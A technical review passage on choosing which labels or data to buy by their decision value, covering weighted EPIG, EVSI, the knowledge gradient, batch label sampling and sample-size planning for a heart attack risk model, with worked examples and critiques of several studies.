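The minimization inside the average is hard to compute. For every candidate and every label it might have, the learner must find the best action under a posterior that rarely has a simple formula. The action may be a price, a dose or a list of probabilities. With 1,000 candidates and 100 simulated labels for each, choosing one label to buy requires 100,000 minimizations.

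### Losses whose best action is an average

For one family of losses, the search has a solution on paper. A *Bregman divergence* starts from a convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards, and defines the loss as

D(z, a) = φ(z) − φ(a) − φ′(a) × (z − a)

This is how far the curve at z lies above the line tangent to it at a. It is zero when a equals z and positive otherwise. If φ(z) = z², it is the squared error (z − a)². For log loss, z is a list with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, a is the list of predicted probabilities, and φ is the sum of each entry times its logarithm. D is then the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class.

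Let m be the mean of z. Choosing an action a instead of m raises the expected loss by D(m, a), which is never negative. The best action is therefore always m, and its expected loss is E[φ(z)] − φ(m). This is the variance of z under squared error and the entropy under log loss.

Huang and colleagues extend this to losses of the form w(z) × D(T(z), a). The weight w(z) makes errors matter more for some outcomes than for others, and T(z) converts the outcome to a different scale. The best action is the mean of T(z), weighted by w(z). Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and errors count three times as much when it is 10. Under squared error, the best prediction is 7.5 instead of 5. The remaining expected loss is 37.5, which is the average weight (2) times the weighted variance (18.75).

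The change of scale introduces the Linex loss, which penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. In its basic form, the loss is 4.39 for an estimate two units too high and 1.14 for an estimate two units too low. This suits property valuation, where an overestimate can do more harm than an underestimate.

The theorem removes the search for the best action but not the averaging over imagined labels and posterior draws. In classification, the weighted version of EPIG takes about as much computation as the ordinary one. In regression with a Gaussian process, unweighted squared error needs no simulation at all. Labelling x reduces the variance of a target prediction by

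(covariance between the target and x)² / (variance at x + noise variance)

and the learner averages this over the targets.

Huang and colleagues show that putting the weights into the training loss and choosing labels in the usual way is not equivalent. Weighted training also changes the model's predictions for the labels that could be bought, so its probabilities for the possible results would be wrong.

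### Tests with matched and unmatched losses

Their first test used a curve with several peaks and dips. The learner started with three labelled points and bought 25 more from a set of evenly spaced candidates. One version aimed to reduce squared error, and the other aimed to reduce that error weighted by the exponential of the curve's height, so errors near the peaks mattered most. The table gives the average losses over 25 runs.

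| How the learner chose points | Ordinary squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343.4 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107.1 |
| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72.06 |

Each rule did best on its own loss. The rule for weighted error did worse than random selection on ordinary error because it chose labels near the peaks and too few on the rest of the curve. The gap between 107.1 and 72.06 is many times the standard errors, which are about two or less. The standard error of 343.4 is 109.5, so the estimated advantage over random selection is much less precise.

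The weighted losses are also on a different scale from the definition in the paper's appendix, which divides by the average weight. Under that definition, a weighted average over 97 test points can be at most 97 times the plain average, a limit of 33 for the rule in the second row. The published figures apparently omit the division, which affects their size but not their order.

The matched rule also had the lowest loss on three small real data sets, which covered how far wet concrete slumps, the resistance of yacht hulls and house prices. The weights in these tests favoured accuracy at low values, which makes sense for yachts because a hull with low resistance needs less power. When the researchers replaced weighted squared error with Linex loss on the house prices, the matched rule's loss was often around a tenth of the unmatched rule's.

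The classification tests covered vehicle silhouettes, satellite images and spoken vowels. Errors on two classes in each data set counted 50 times as much as errors on the others. Weighted EPIG acquired more labels from those two classes and reduced the weighted log loss. The method worked with random forests, which do not update by Bayes' rule, even though its calculations treated each tree as a draw from a posterior.

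The researchers chose all the weights before the experiments and didn't base them on a real decision. The results are good evidence that the method reduces the loss it is given, but they don't help a company decide what its loss should be.

### Decisions the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers decisions whose best action is a mean, or a weighted mean on some scale. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, the best prediction is the median, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to any choice from a fixed list, such as whether to flag a message, whether to adopt a treatment, or which of three drugs to prescribe, because the options cannot be averaged.

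Counting classification errors is a choice of this kind, which is why Huang and colleagues did not report accuracy. They say there is no reason to expect their rules to achieve the highest accuracy.

Weighted log loss is not always a good substitute. In the message example, a missed urgent message costs nine times as much as a false alarm, so one could give the urgent class a weight of nine. The weighted EPIG score is then 7.9 for the first label and 4.5 for the second. This reduces the first label's lead from a factor of 3.6 to 1.8, but the company would still buy the first label, which saves nothing. Although the weights account for the cost of each error, the score still includes changes in probability that never cross the 10% threshold.

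When there are only a few actions, the learner can easily find the best one by comparing their expected payoffs. It is harder to estimate those payoffs after each label the learner might receive, and most single labels would not change the choice.

### The chance of picking the wrong treatment

In *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data*, Sundin, Schulam and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor choosing between two treatments for a new patient. The doctor's model learns from past records in which some kinds of patient almost never received one of the treatments, so it has to extrapolate for those patients. They prove that, under certain conditions, this imbalance raises the lower limit on the chance of choosing the wrong treatment.

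They call a wrong choice a *Type S error*, because the model has the sign of the treatment effect wrong. If the difference between the two outcomes is normally distributed, the estimated chance of this error is

Ψ(−|expected difference| / standard deviation of the difference)

where Ψ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With an expected difference of two points and a standard deviation of four, the chance is 31%. If more data cut the standard deviation to two and left the expected difference unchanged, it would fall to 16%. The learner requests the data with the lowest expected chance of error afterwards.

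Experimenting on one patient to improve another's treatment is usually unethical. Sundin and colleagues therefore had the learner query an expert about how a past patient would have fared on the other treatment. They tested this with a simulated expert that gave noisy answers.

The estimated and actual error rates correlated at about 0.7 across 1,200 simulated data sets. The main test used data on 747 participants in an infant health programme, with simulated outcomes. For each participant in turn, the model learned from 100 of the others and then made its queries. The share of correct decisions rose significantly after a single query, and faster than when queries were chosen by uncertainty sampling or for information about the model in general.

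A rule that sought information about the patient's outcomes, without calculating the chance of error, was also among the fastest, so much of the gain may come from concentrating on the right patient. Minimizing the chance of error directly did slightly worse than maximizing information about whether the choice was right. This resembles the earlier finding that using log loss can lead to fewer classification errors than counting errors directly.

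Another weakness of the formula is that its standard deviation includes the random variation in individual outcomes, so the estimated chance of error would stay above zero even if the doctor knew which treatment was better on average.

### Uncertainty about which treatment is best

Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, removed that variation and allowed any number of treatments. They calculate the probability that each treatment has the highest expected payoff for the patient, and buy the record expected to leave the least entropy in those probabilities. For each candidate record, the steps are:

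1. Draw a possible outcome for the record and retrain the model with it.
2. Draw many possible sets of expected payoffs from the updated model, one payoff per treatment.
3. Count how often each treatment comes first, and calculate the entropy of those shares.
4. Repeat for other possible outcomes, and average the entropies.

Filstroff and colleagues explain why broader measures of information can fail here. A record can reveal a lot about the model's parameters but nothing about this patient. It can also sharpen the prediction for a treatment that has almost no chance of being the best.

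The method extends to several patients, but the number of possible combinations of best treatments grows quickly, reaching about 3.5 billion with three treatments and 20 patients. The researchers instead add up the entropies for the individual patients. This sum is an upper limit on the joint entropy, and the two are close when the best treatments for different patients are nearly independent.

In tests on simulated and real data, Filstroff and colleagues found that their method led to correct decisions more often than existing alternatives. The method takes a lot of computation because it retrains the model for every imagined outcome of every candidate, although much of this work can run in parallel.

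### When two treatments are almost equally good

Being unsure which treatment is best matters only if the wrong choice is costly. Suppose a patient can have one of three treatments. A is worth £10,000 in net monetary benefit. B is worth £10,010 or £9,990 with equal probability. C is worth £20,000 with probability 0.05 and £5,000 otherwise, independently of B. The doctor can buy one record, which reveals the exact value of either B or C.

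| | Today | After the record on B | After the record on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the wrong treatment | 52.5% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Entropy of the best treatment | 1.24 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Expected payoff of the best choice | £10,000 | £10,005 | £10,500 |

The record on B reduces both the chance of error and the entropy far more than the record on C does, but its EVSI is only £5, compared with £500 for the record on C. Nearly all of the doctor's uncertainty is about whether A or B is better, and the wrong choice between them costs £10.

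Minimizing the chance of error agrees with EVSI when every wrong choice costs the same, and minimizing entropy agrees with it when the payoff is the log score for stating which treatment is best. Neither condition holds for a health service, where some mistakes cost more than others. The tests above could not reveal this problem because they measured the share of correct decisions, which counts a £10 mistake the same as a £10,000 one.

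Entropy, like log loss, still has a practical advantage when no single record could change the doctor's choice, because it can distinguish records that bring a change closer from ones that don't. A learner could rank records by EVSI and use entropy only when every record's EVSI is zero. Filstroff and colleagues already assume a known payoff for each outcome, so their posterior draws would be enough to calculate both EVSI and entropy.

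### Training a network to make the decision

Retraining a model for every imagined outcome is too slow when a doctor needs an answer within minutes. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) do most of the computing in advance by training a neural network on many simulated problems. (This is not the Huang behind the Bregman method.) The network can then propose a good query without calculating the value of queries each time. They define the value of a query as the expected rise in the payoff of the best decision, which is EVSI under another name.

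The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and has two outputs. One predicts the outcomes that the decision depends on. The other gives each candidate query a probability of being chosen. In training, the network picks a query, receives the simulated answer and updates its predictions. The reward is the rise in the expected utility of the best decision. Rewards from later queries count too, so the network can learn to make a purchase that helps only after further purchases.

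One test used the simulated problem of Filstroff and colleagues, with four treatments and 100 new patients. The network made a significantly larger share of correct decisions than five other methods, including the entropy method. A correct choice scored one and a wrong one zero, so this test also did not account for the size of mistakes. Another test involved finding the three best settings for a machine-learning model. The network did best on all four sets of problems, with the clearest lead in the first ten queries.

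Huang, Acerbi and colleagues warn that the trained network's performance could suffer if the real problem differs from the simulated ones or if the payoff changes after training. In health economics, for example, a new price for a QALY would change the payoff. The reward also depends on the network's own predictions, so overconfident predictions could make a useless query look valuable. Training needs a lot of data and can be unstable when rewards are rare, as they are when most labels change nothing.

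### Choosing labels to reduce classification errors

Some active learners need to minimize the number of errors, a goal the Bregman theorem doesn't cover. For these learners, a single label may change no prediction and so have no value on its own. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition*, avoid this problem by valuing a whole plan for buying labels, which gives each kind of example a probability of being labelled. Slightly raising that probability for many similar examples can lower the expected number of errors, even if one label would change no prediction.

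Their theory applies to large samples. With n examples, the expected error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by approximately

tr(H × I⁻¹) / 2n

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The matrix I is the Fisher information that the plan's data would provide about the model's parameters. H measures how fast errors increase when each parameter is wrong, which depends on how far the parameter moves the boundary between classes. If J is the information from one label, the value of that label is proportional to tr(H × I⁻¹ × J × I⁻¹). With a single parameter, this is simply H × J / I².

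The formula gives a clear example of uncertainty sampling going wrong. Suppose two measurements describe each example, and the true boundary is the vertical line where the first measurement is zero. The class depends only on the first measurement, with a probability of e^t/(1 + e^t) at value t. If the learner has so far labelled at random, the value of a label is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (1 + second measurement²)

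where p is the probability of the first class. An example at (0, 0) has p = 0.5 and scores 0.25. An example at (1, 2) has p = 0.73 and scores 0.98, almost four times as much, although its class is less uncertain. Labels far from the centre along the boundary reveal more about its angle, and a small error in the angle causes many wrong predictions.

The boundary is unknown in practice, so the learner first labels a random pilot sample, fits a model to it, and uses that model to estimate H and I. The table gives error rates for a simulated problem with three classes and for satellite images with six. The column headings give the percentage of training examples that are labeled, including the pilot sample.

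| How the learner chose labels after the pilot | Simulated, 10% | Satellite, 10% | Satellite, 20% | Satellite, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.21% | 18.51% | 16.16% | 15.64% |
| Highest entropy | 15.18% | 17.10% | 15.71% | 15.68% |
| Smallest margin | 15.16% | 17.25% | 15.63% | 15.64% |
| Information about all parameters | 15.16% | 17.82% | 15.84% | 15.72% |
| Classification risk | 15.14% | 17.47% | 15.68% | 15.66% |

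The new rule performed best in the simulation, but it beat random selection by only 0.07 percentage points and the next best rule by less than the standard errors. On the satellite images, it beat the rule that seeks information about all parameters, most clearly at 20% and 30%. Entropy and margin sampling had lower average error rates than the new rule at 10%, even though they ignore the shape of the boundary. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan do not claim that their rule is generally better than these simpler ones.

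Two features of the satellite test may have limited the rule's performance. The pilot used half of the labels in the 10% budget, so the rule chose only 222 of the 444 and had to estimate the boundaries between six classes from the other 222. The model also assumes that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution. If they don't, the rule improves the best boundary possible under that assumption, which may not be the true one. The main derivation treats all errors as equally costly. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan expect the approach to extend to unequal costs, which the company with £45 and £5 errors would need, but leave this to later work.

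## Buying labels in batches and deciding when to stop

A company that buys labels one at a time has to decide after each one whether to buy another. The simplest rule is to buy the next label if its EVSI exceeds its price and to stop otherwise. This is a one-step rule because the EVSI is calculated as if the next label were the last.

The one-step rule already fails for the small trial with the Beta(2,3) prior, where data from one participant are worth £0 per patient and data from two are worth £142.86. Suppose the decision affects 1,000 patients, each participant costs £2,000, and the trial costs nothing to set up. The rule stops before the first participant, so the health service never runs a two-participant trial that would cost £4,000 and be worth £142,857.

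Scoring labels by log loss helps a learner rank them but not decide when to stop buying them, because a score in bits can't be compared directly with a price in pounds.

### Why a little information can be worthless

Suppose a new treatment works with probability 0.4. Adopting it gains £1,000 per patient if it works and loses £1,000 if it doesn't. A test gives the right answer with probability q. A positive result makes adoption worthwhile only if q is above 0.6, and the test is then worth £1,000 × (q − 0.6). A test with 55% accuracy therefore has no value, even though it is better than a coin toss. A test with 70% accuracy is worth £100, and a perfect test is worth £400.

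Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains this by noting that each action is best for a range of beliefs. Evidence that leaves the decision maker's belief inside that range doesn't change which action is best.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version in 1984. Under their conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, even if a larger amount is worth a lot. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) states that there must be finitely many possible truths and results. As information increases from nothing, the probabilities of the results must also change smoothly, and the best action must move away from today's choice without a jump.

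The last condition can fail when two actions have the same expected value before any new data are collected. If the treatment above had a 0.5 chance of working, every percentage point of accuracy beyond 50% would be worth £10. Likewise, with a Beta(2,2) prior, the first participant in a trial would be worth £500.

Chade and Schlee note that when the conditions hold, nobody buys information in small quantities, and demand jumps as the price changes. A slight fall in price can take a buyer from no data to a large study. The value of the data can't keep accelerating, because it can't exceed the value of perfect information. They cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that each extra independent observation is eventually worth less than the one before. The value often follows an S-shaped curve as the sample size grows, starting almost flat, then steepening and finally levelling off.

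Whitmeyer objects that the flat start depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move beliefs, and lets the buyer choose the most useful evidence of each amount. The first small amount then always has a positive value. For instance, a 1% chance of seeing the results of the two-participant trial is worth 1% of £142.86. But a buyer can't get a fraction of a label or a trial participant, so the one-step rule still has to value whole ones.

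### Choosing which option to measure

The *knowledge gradient* is EVSI applied to choosing the best of several options. At each step, the researcher calculates how much one more measurement of each option would raise the expected payoff of the final choice, and measures the option with the highest value. If beliefs and measurement errors are normally distributed, n measurements of one option are worth

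s × [h(z) + z × Ψ(z)], where z = −gap / s and s = v / √(v + w/n)

The gap is the distance between the option's estimated payoff and the best estimated payoff among the others, v is the variance of the researcher's belief about the option's payoff, and w is the variance between individual measurements. s is the standard deviation of the change that the measurements would make to the estimate, Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution, and h is the height of the normal curve. The knowledge gradient sets n to one.

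Suppose the current treatment has a known payoff of £0 per patient, and the health service can study two new ones. Treatment B has an estimated payoff of −£1,000, with a standard deviation of £1,000. Treatment C has an estimated payoff of £0, with a standard deviation of £100. For both treatments, results vary between patients with a standard deviation of £4,000. The table gives the EVSI per future patient.

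| Patients studied | EVSI, treatment B | Per patient studied | EVSI, treatment C | Per patient studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.001 | £0.001 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 5 | £3.63 | £0.73 | £2.23 | £0.45 |
| 17 | £26.71 | £1.57 | £4.09 | £0.24 |
| 50 | £54.17 | £1.08 | £6.94 | £0.14 |
| 100 | £66.66 | £0.67 | £9.68 | £0.10 |
| No limit | £83.32 | | £39.89 | |

The knowledge gradient selects C because the first patient's result is worth £1 on C and a tenth of a penny on B. But results from 50 patients are worth almost eight times as much on B as on C. B might be far better than the current treatment, but one patient's result would almost never be enough to show it.

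Frazier and Powell (2010) proposed a rule for such cases in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*. For each option, the researcher finds the block of repeated measurements with the highest average value per measurement, then ranks the options by that average. B's best block is 17 patients, with an average value of £1.57 per patient, so B ranks above C. The researcher takes one measurement of the top-ranked option, updates the estimates and repeats the calculation. According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a reading list on Warren Powell's website, the ordinary knowledge gradient can perform poorly when the value curve is S-shaped, and the block version gives good results when the S-shape is pronounced.

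The same average can replace one-step EVSI in the stopping rule. With the Beta(2,3) prior, the best block is two participants, which averages £71.43 per participant for each future patient, compared with £53.57 for a block of four and £30.77 for a block of ten. For 1,000 future patients, the block of two is worth £71,429 per participant. This is far above the £2,000 price, so the service starts the trial.

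Frazier and Powell also show that ignoring some options is often better. With 17 treatments like B and 17 patients to study, giving each treatment one patient is worth less than 2p per future patient. Giving all 17 patients to one treatment is worth £26.71, even though the service learns nothing about the other 16.

The block rule assumes that the researcher can afford the whole block. If the researcher can afford only two patients, studying B is worth 13p and studying C is worth £1.41, but a researcher following the rule would still start with B.

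Given unlimited measurements, the knowledge gradient eventually finds the best option, but this guarantee means little to a buyer with a limited budget. *Sequential Sampling to Myopically Maximize the Expected Value of Information* calculated the EVSI of each step more exactly than earlier methods did. In its experiments, the harm from looking only one step ahead typically outweighed that improvement beyond a few dozen measurements.

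### The value of being able to stop

Even a buyer who considers blocks of every size can stop too early. Suppose the treatment decision affects only 25 patients, and each participant still costs £2,000. Data from two participants would be worth £3,571 but cost £4,000, and no other fixed number of participants would be worth the cost either, so the buyer would stop.

The service can instead recruit one participant, and recruit a second only if the first responds, because otherwise the second could not change the decision. This plan is also worth £3,571, but the service pays for the second participant only 40% of the time, so the average cost is £2,800. On average, the service is £771 better off than with no trial.

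*Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* uses dynamic programming to include this benefit, as some sequential clinical trials do. The optimal solution applies to comparing one uncertain option with a known standard. The researchers used it to derive approximate rules for several uncertain options, and in their numerical experiments these rules did better than any earlier procedure they knew of.

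### A stopping rule for activity labels

Olayinka (2026), in *HB-PVI*, tested a one-step stopping rule on recordings from 47 people. Each person carried one phone on the wrist and another in a pocket while doing everyday activities, and a model had to recognize nine activities from the sensor data. A general model, trained on other people, already achieved a mean F1 of 0.904. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed activities and false detections.)

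The system could buy up to ten labels per person, each for one minute of recording, and use them to adapt the model in one of four ways. An *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters inserted into the network, was the most successful on average. Olayinka expressed all costs in units of F1. In the main analysis, a label cost 0.001, the computation for adapting the model cost 0.0005, and the penalty if adaptation made the model worse was 0.01.

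The system also followed a minimum-benefit rule, which let it adapt the model only if the probability of a gain above 0.01 was at least 90% and the probability of a loss was at most 10%. At each state, it simulated 256 possible results for the next label and bought the label only if its EVSI exceeded its price.

Under the main settings, EVSI was exactly zero at all 470 states, so the system bought no labels and used the general model for everyone. Olayinka then varied the costs and the minimum benefit in 216 combinations, which produced 10,152 policy decisions. EVSI was positive in 72 of them, all for the same person and all with the minimum benefit set to zero. In those 72 decisions, the system bought all ten labels at prices up to 0.001 and one label at higher prices. The figures for the higher prices don't quite fit the stopping rule, because the system reportedly bought a label every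 time, even where it cost 0.01 and the average EVSI was listed as 0.0096.

One-step EVSI can be zero even when a block of labels is valuable, so the system might have missed a worthwhile purchase. The next table tests this for the adapter. The fourth column, calculated from the individual scores Olayinka published, gives the average gain if the system knew whom the adapter would help and used it only for them.

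| Labels per person | Price of the labels | Mean gain in F1, everyone adapted | Mean gain, adapted only where it helps | Mean utility after costs, everyone adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.0030 | −0.00434 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.00118 | 0.0032 | −0.00894 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00198 | 0.0035 | −0.01129 |

Buying ten labels for everyone to use with the adapter would not have been justified, even with a longer lookahead. The labels raised mean F1 by 0.00198 but cost 0.010, and the adapter made the model worse for 13 of the 47 people. Even with perfect knowledge of whom the adapter would help, the gain would have been about a third of the cost.

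The case is closer for a single label, since perfect knowledge would have produced a gain of 0.0030 and a label needs a gain of only 0.001 to be worth buying. But the system's predictions of who would be harmed were less accurate than assuming the average rate of harm for everyone. The other ways of adapting the model might allow larger gains. Combining the adapter with retraining of the network's final layer raised F1 by more than 0.01 for 21% of people after ten labels, but lowered it by as much for 26%. Olayinka gives no individual scores for this method.

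The minimum-benefit rule explains some of the zero EVSI values. After ten labels, only five of the 47 people had gained more than 0.01 from the adapter, so the estimated probability of such a gain could seldom reach 90%. Setting the minimum benefit to zero still required a 90% probability of some gain. The effect is clearest in the 36 combinations where labels were free. In 14 of these, collecting ten labels and using the adapter for everyone gave higher utility than Olayinka's policy, which turned down nearly all the free labels because their EVSI was zero. Maximizing expected utility alone would have favored adapting the model in those cases.

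There was also little to gain because the general model was already highly accurate. In an earlier study of the same 47 people, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, six labels per person raised mean F1 from 0.880 to 0.926. At Olayinka's prices, that gain would easily have covered the cost of the labels. The two studies used different training and test procedures, so their results are not directly comparable, but the decision to buy nothing clearly depends on the model as well as the prices.

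### Why the highest-scoring labels make a poor batch

Olayinka's system went through the labels in a fixed order. An active learner can choose which examples to label, but in practice it usually has to pick many at once. Hu and Mussmann point out that hundreds of separate rounds are hard to organize with human annotators, and that batches are generally cheaper even when a language model does the labelling.

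Scoring every example separately and sending the top 20 to the annotators can waste money on near-duplicates, because similar examples get similar scores. In the earlier message example, a label for one of 11 similar messages saved £16, before subtracting the label's price, and left an expected error cost of £6 on the other ten. A second label from that group can therefore save at most £6, although each message scores £16 on its own. If a label for a message from another group would save £10, the company should buy one label from each group and save £26. Buying the two labels with the highest scores would save at most £22.

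To value a batch correctly, the learner has to average over every combination of labels that could come back. A batch of 20 examples has 1,048,576 combinations with two classes and 10²⁰ with ten. There are also far too many possible batches to compare, so learners usually build a batch by adding examples one at a time. *BatchBALD* does this for BALD, the score that measures information about the model's parameters. Hu and Mussmann show that the number of posterior draws needed to estimate the probabilities of all these combinations can grow exponentially with batch size.

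### Filling a batch with imagined labels

Hu and Mussmann's alternative, *Partial Batch Label Sampling*, replaces the full set of combinations with a small random sample. It uses EPIG, the expected information about the cases to predict, and works as follows:

1. Draw ten sets of imagined labels for the whole pool from the current model. Within each set, the labels are consistent with one another, so similar messages tend to get the same label.
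2. Add the example with the highest EPIG to the batch.
3. Make ten copies of the model, and update each one as if the imagined label from its own set were true.
4. Score the remaining examples with every copy, and add the example with the highest average score.
5. Update the copies again and repeat until the batch is full. Then discard the imagined labels and send the batch to the annotators.

After one example enters the batch, its near-duplicates score lower, because every copy of the model already has a label for something similar. Each score involves only the candidate's label and one target's label at a time, so the learner never needs the probability of a whole combination of labels. The expected loss from using a sample shrinks with the square root of the number of sets. For a batch of 20, the method takes about 200 times as much computation as scoring the pool once, but the ten copies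 of the model can run in parallel.

Hu and Mussmann tested the method on 11 tabular, text and image data sets, with three labelling budgets and ten rounds of purchases. They repeated every test ten times. The table shows how often each method had the highest accuracy or one not significantly below it, first among Bayesian methods and then among simpler rules.

| Method | Among Bayesian methods | Among simpler rules |
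|---|---|---|
| Partial Batch Label Sampling | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| The same, with one set of most likely labels | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Highest EPIG scores | 68.3% | |
| BatchBALD, batches of 10 only | 51.2% | |
| GALAXY, a graph-based rule | | 72.7% |
| Uncertainty sampling | | 71.4% |
| Random selection | | 36.1% |

BatchBALD has results only for batches of 10. With batches of 20, it did not finish one round in the time the new method took to finish all 10 rounds.

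Similar methods can easily tie here because ten runs are often too few to tell them apart. The percentages also imply 363 comparisons, whereas Hu and Mussmann describe 330. The extra 33 are apparently the starting points, before any labels are bought, when all the methods should tie. A separate paired comparison gives stronger evidence that the new method has better accuracy and log loss than taking the highest EPIG scores. Its lead over uncertainty sampling is less consistent, and most of the tests had only two classes.

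Buying labels in batches seems to lose little accuracy when the learner avoids duplicates. In another test, the researchers bought 200 labels either one at a time or in batches of 20. Partial Batch Label Sampling mostly matched the accuracy of buying one at a time with EPIG, while choosing the 20 highest-scoring examples for each batch did worse.

These tests had fixed budgets, so they do not show when a company should stop buying labels. The company could choose each batch by EPIG, use the model's posterior draws to estimate the batch's EVSI in pounds, and buy the batch only if its EVSI exceeds its price. Twenty labels together can change predictions that no single label would change, so the company would be less likely to stop because of a misleading EVSI of zero. However, it could not stop partway through a batch. In the trial for 25 patients, being able to stop partway saved an average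 of £1,200 and turned a loss into a gain.

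## Collecting more patients to train or validate a clinical prediction model

A hospital that wants to predict which heart attack patients will die within a month also has to pay for training data, because each labelled example is a patient whom staff follow until they know the outcome. The hospital usually takes patients as they arrive instead of choosing them, so its decision is how many more to enrol, as in a clinical trial.

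### Net benefit at a risk threshold

Doctors commonly use a prediction model by picking a risk threshold z and treating every patient whose predicted risk is at least z. The choice of threshold implies how they weigh the benefit of treating a patient who will have the event against the harm of treating one who won't. A doctor with a 10% threshold is indifferent about treating patients whose risk is exactly 10%. Of ten such patients, one will have the event and nine won't, so the benefit of treating the one must equal the total harm of treating the other nine. The company whose errors cost £45 and £5 reached the same 10% threshold by starting from those costs.

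*Decision-curve net benefit*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses this exchange rate to put both kinds of result on one scale:

net benefit = TP − FP × z/(1 − z)

TP (true positives) is the share of all patients whom the doctor treats and who would have the event, and FP (false positives) is the share whom the doctor treats but who would not. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so it differs from net monetary benefit, which is measured in money. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 patients will have the event and the threshold is 10%.

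| Strategy | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 120 | 880 | 22.2 |
| Use the model | 80 | 220 | 55.6 |

The model misses 40 events but is still the best choice, because it spares 660 people a needless treatment.

Treating a patient whose true risk is p adds (p − z)/(1 − z) to the total, which is negative when p is below the threshold z. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the model gives 100 of the 1,000 patients a risk of 12% when their true risk is 7%. The doctor treats them all, which lowers the total by 100 × 0.03/0.9, or 3.3 true positives. If the model instead gave them a risk of 30% when their true risk was 25%, the error would not change the total, since treatment is right at either risk. More training data therefore have value only if they move patients' predicted risks to the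 correct side of the threshold.

### Simulating a larger training sample

Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, define EVSI as the expected rise in net benefit from adding a given number of new patients to the existing sample. Their algorithm needs only the existing data:

1. Give each patient in the sample a random weight. The reweighted sample stands for one population from which the data could have come.
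2. Fit the prediction model to the reweighted sample, and treat its predictions as the patients' true risks.
3. Draw the planned number of future patients from this population, and generate each one's outcome at random from their true risk.
4. Add the simulated patients to the original sample and refit the model.
5. Use the true risks from step 2 to calculate the net benefit of the refitted model, the original model, treating everyone, and the "true" model itself.
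6. Repeat many times and average.

EVSI is the average net benefit with the enlarged sample minus that of the best strategy available today. Replacing the refitted model with the "true" one in this calculation gives the EVPI.

Step 1, the Bayesian bootstrap, takes the place of drawing inputs from a prior. The method needs no inner loop of posterior draws because treatment decisions are based on the refitted model, and the true risks are used only to evaluate those decisions. Omitting the inner loop also avoids the upward bias of nested simulation.

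One step of the published algorithm does not quite match its definition of EVSI. Under the definition, the hospital sees the new data and then chooses between using the model and treating everyone. The algorithm picks the better strategy once, from the averages over all simulations, so it can miss the value of changing strategy in response to the data.

### More patients for a heart attack model

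Safari and colleagues tried the method on GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 40,830 heart attack patients. An earlier analysis had found an EVPI of zero with the full data set, so they drew 1,000 patients at random and treated them as the only data available. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict death within 30 days, and set the threshold at 1%. To scale up the results, they assumed doctors would use the model for all roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year.

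| Further patients | Gain in net benefit per decision | Extra true positives a year | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000049 | 39 | 44% |
| 16,000 | 0.00010 | 82 | 92% |
| No limit | 0.00011 | 89 | 100% |

Data from another 1,000 patients would add about one true positive per 20,000 uses of the model, or one about every 40 years at a hospital with 500 heart attacks a year. The gain is small partly because the threshold is low. The patients whom more data would reclassify mostly have true risks close to 1%, where treating and not treating are almost equally good. If 2% of patients were on the wrong side of the threshold by half a percentage point, correcting all of them would add only one true positive per 10,000 patients.

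An extra true positive is one more patient whom the model correctly flags as someone who would die within 30 days without effective treatment. Flagging the patient does not necessarily save their life, because the benefit depends on what doctors can do for them.

These figures all leave out the cost of collecting the data. Suppose enrolling and following a patient costs £500 and the model is used for ten years. The first 1,000 patients would cost £500,000 and add 390 true positives, at about £1,300 each. The next 15,000 would cost £7.5 million and add 430, at about £17,400 each. Whether either cost is justified depends on how well the treatment works. Both could be if it saves one flagged patient in five, but neither might be if it saves only one in a thousand.

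The "true" models in step 2 are another weakness, because they all come from the same 1,000 patients. The sample has about 74 deaths and 13 candidate predictors, or fewer than six deaths per predictor, and a model fitted to so few deaths tends to predict risks that are too extreme. Safari and colleagues suggest that analysts could shrink the coefficients when they fit the "true" model. Every "true" model also has the same form as the hospital's model, so the method leaves out what a larger sample might reveal about relationships missing from that model.

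The researchers could have tested the forecast of 0.000049 directly in GUSTO-I by fitting the model to 1,000 patients, then to 2,000, and comparing the net benefit of the two versions among the remaining patients. Repeating this with many random samples would show whether the forecast is about right. They report results from one sample and no such comparison.

### Where the usual rules would stop

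Most researchers who plan a prediction model now use criteria that Richard Riley and colleagues developed. The criteria give the sample sizes needed to keep overfitting low, to keep the model from looking much better on its training data than it really is, and to estimate the average risk precisely. The recommended sample size is the largest of the three.

For the heart attack model, the criteria require 2,013, 610 and 106 patients. Safari and colleagues attribute these numbers to the ratio of observed to expected deaths, the calibration slope and the c-statistic, which appears to be a mix-up with the criteria for validation studies. The standard formula for estimating a risk of 7.4% to within five percentage points, (1.96/0.05)² × 0.074 × 0.926, gives 106. The 2,013 patients are needed to limit overfitting.

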